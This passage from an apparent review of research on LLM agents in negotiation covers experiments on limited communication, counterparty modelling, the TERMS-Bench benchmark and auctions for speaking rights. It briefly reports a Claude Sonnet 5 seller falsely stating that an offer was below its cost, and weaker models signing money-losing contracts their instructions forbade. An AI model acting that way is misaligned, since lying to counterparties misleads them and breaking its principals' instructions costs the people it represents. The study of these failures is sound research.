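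The evidence is thin, however. The test used only six markets, and B had the greater opportunity to extract in all of them. If a single market goes from no deal to the best deal, the average rises by 16.7 points. Erdogan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these changes, and their intervals for other results cover differences between markets, not between repeated runs of the same market. If each model were equally likely to change in either direction, at least eight of ten would change in this direction about 5% of the time. The models also faced the same six markets, so their results are not independent.

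A higher message limit also gives agents more chances to make an offer. With a limit of twelve messages, each agent can make five proposals, but with a limit of two, only A can make one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional offers rather than from what the agents learned about each other.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, narrowed the channel differently, by removing words. In their experiments, a supplier and a buyer negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, and the supplier considers both equally likely, so the private information is exactly one bit. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations of up to ten rounds. In one version, the agents could write freely alongside their offers. In another, they could only make numerical offers and accept or reject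 them. The table shows the share of the best possible joint profit that the agents achieved.

| Models | Offers with text | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable from each company | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Least capable from each company | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| All nine | 95.4% | 92.8% |

Removing all text lowered scores by 2.6 points on average, while the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 7.9 points even with text. A model's skill therefore mattered more than how much it could communicate, and the strongest models did almost as well without text. The agreement rate fell slightly without text, from 98.9% to 96.4%.

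Numbers were enough because a buyer's offer can reveal whether demand is high or low. Buyers who spoke first proposed an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to the ideal quantities of 80 and 40. Suppliers who spoke first did not know the demand and proposed about 60, halfway between the two ideal quantities.

The agents were slow, though, compared with Liang and Xu's Bayesian benchmark, an equilibrium in which both sides draw rational conclusions from every offer. The benchmark took 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took 2.98 with text and 3.15 without. Each round of delay lowered a party's profit by 10% to 60%, depending on the condition. After this reduction, the agents kept 66.2% of the best possible profit, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The strongest models took the most rounds, but used them to find better contracts.

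When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's side received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The same pattern appeared when agents could send only numbers, so it does not depend on persuasive language.

### Knowing what the other side wants and using it

An agent may have all the information it needs and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated knowing the other side's preferences from being able to bargain with that knowledge. A buyer and a seller, both played by the model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a list that sorted the other's preferences into critical, important and flexible, and each of these four conditions was run 100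 times.

Giving the seller the list raised the buyer's result from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is the worst feasible contract and 1 is ideal. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error and could be chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller. A skilful seller would use the list to concede terms that matter more to the buyer in return for a higher price.

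The agents did understand the list. Cosentino and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that, by the middle of a negotiation, about 70% of informed agents' inferences about the other side's main preferences were correct. But these agents then made concessions without asking for much in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not. The final price depended far more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

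When both agents had to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer, deals came no closer to an efficient outcome, and the share of informed negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025. GPT-6 Sol could exploit exact values in the two-resource trade, so not all language models fail to use such knowledge. The car sale also had more terms to weigh against each other, which may have made it harder.

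Another way to separate knowledge from skill is to replace the counterparty with a program whose rules the experimenters know. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 models played 1,800 price negotiations against a program whose price limit, urgency and stance (one of three, from conciliatory to aggressive) were hidden. Because the program's rules are fixed, the researchers could calculate a near-optimal strategy to compare the models against.

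All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but they captured only between 52% and 69% of the available gain. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than the 39% captured by a simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models help in two stages. First they supplied the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits, given everything it had done so far. This closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the near-optimal strategy. Then they revealed the traits themselves, which closed the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore had trouble acting well under uncertainty, even with correct probabilities. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, still had 98% of its gap left after learning the traits, so it could make little use of them.

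When the program's wording also revealed its stance, every model captured less of the available gain, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led agents to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them. A rational agent facing a fixed program can ignore a hint, so extra information should never hurt it. The loss therefore comes from how the models handled the hint. In the auctions, by contrast, the other agents also changed their prices when they learned more, so an agent could not have protected itself by ignoring the information.

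The weakest models in the supply study signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Two models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these contracts. A program that checks each party's profit before signing would prevent such contracts.

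In the bargaining experiment of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price at which it would lose money, and in 11 of those cases it recommended rejection in its own explanation. This may be partly because the required format put the decision before the explanation. Another negotiation failed because a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely wrote that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, GPT-5.1, took this into account and made a final offer of 26, which would have benefited both, but the seller refused it. As with other cheap talk, a longer message would not have made the seller's claim more reliable.

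### Was there room for the information?

All of these agents had enough space to describe what they wanted. The table roughly estimates one side's private information in each experiment, at 7 bits per number.

| Negotiation | One side's private information | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | High or low demand | 1 |
| Sale of one item | A value or a cost | 7 |
| Trade in two resources | Two values | 14 |
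| Price negotiation with a program | A limit, an urgency and a stance | 16 |
| Trade in ten resources | Ten values | 70 |
| Car sale | 20 weights | 140 |

Even the description for the car sale would fit into about 40 tokens of ordinary prose. In the resource trades and the car sale, the value of an outcome is also a sum of separate parts, so the value of one item doesn't depend on the others. The exponential lower bounds concern preferences without this structure, so these experiments do not test them.

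The results bear more on the theory of self-interested agents than on language models. In the two-resource trade and the auctions, several strong models achieved more together when they knew less about each other. Economists had long known that information that benefits one party can lower everyone's total gain, and their argument applies to any self-interested agents. An agent's designer therefore has a reason to keep some messages short even when tokens are free.

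### Agents that bid for the right to speak

In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limited the tokens agents could use in tasks where all agents worked towards the same answer. They divided the facts needed for each problem among several agents, so that no agent could solve it alone. In each round, every agent drafted a message, and a trained network estimated how much the draft would help the team relative to its length. This estimate was the agent's bid in an auction, which selected the set of drafts with the highest total bid that fit within the round's token budget.

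Suppose the budget is 100 tokens, and three agents offer drafts of 60, 50 and 40 tokens with bids of 6, 5 and 4.5. The first and third drafts fit together and have the highest total bid, 10.5, so those two agents speak. Under the auction's VCG charges, each speaker pays for what it displaces. Without the first agent, the other two would both have spoken, for a total of 9.5 instead of 4.5, so the first agent pays 5. The third agent pays nothing, because the second draft would not fit alongside the first even if the third agent were absent. During training, these charges lower an agent's reward, so it learns to speak only when its message is worth the space. Depending on its bid, an agent may send its full draft, a summary or a few keywords, or stay silent.

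On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method answered 96.2% correctly using about 6.2 million tokens. Four other methods for teams of agents scored between 88.2% and 95.8% and used 7.5 to 26 million tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the method scored 84.3%, slightly above the best alternative's 84.0%.

The agents also adapted to the size of the budget. They stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject, when they had 100,000 tokens for the whole MMLU task, and 3% to 6% of the time when they had a million. We can't tell from Fan and colleagues' measurements of how the agents spoke how much accuracy they lost with the smaller budget.

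Another comparison suggests that unlimited talk can reduce accuracy. When training did not penalise agents for speaking, they used nearly twice as many tokens, and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 77.5% on MMLU and from 96.2% to 88.3% on GSM8K. But these agents were trained with different rewards, so the drop does not isolate the effect of a limit on otherwise identical agents. All the agents ran on a GPT-4 model from 2023, and newer models may handle long discussions better.

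The shared goal matters as much as the budget. An agent on a team has no reason to hide or exaggerate facts, so the auction only has to select the most useful messages. In a negotiation, a supplier's agent might bid high to make a misleading claim. The charge depends on the bids and lengths of the messages, whether or not the claim is true.
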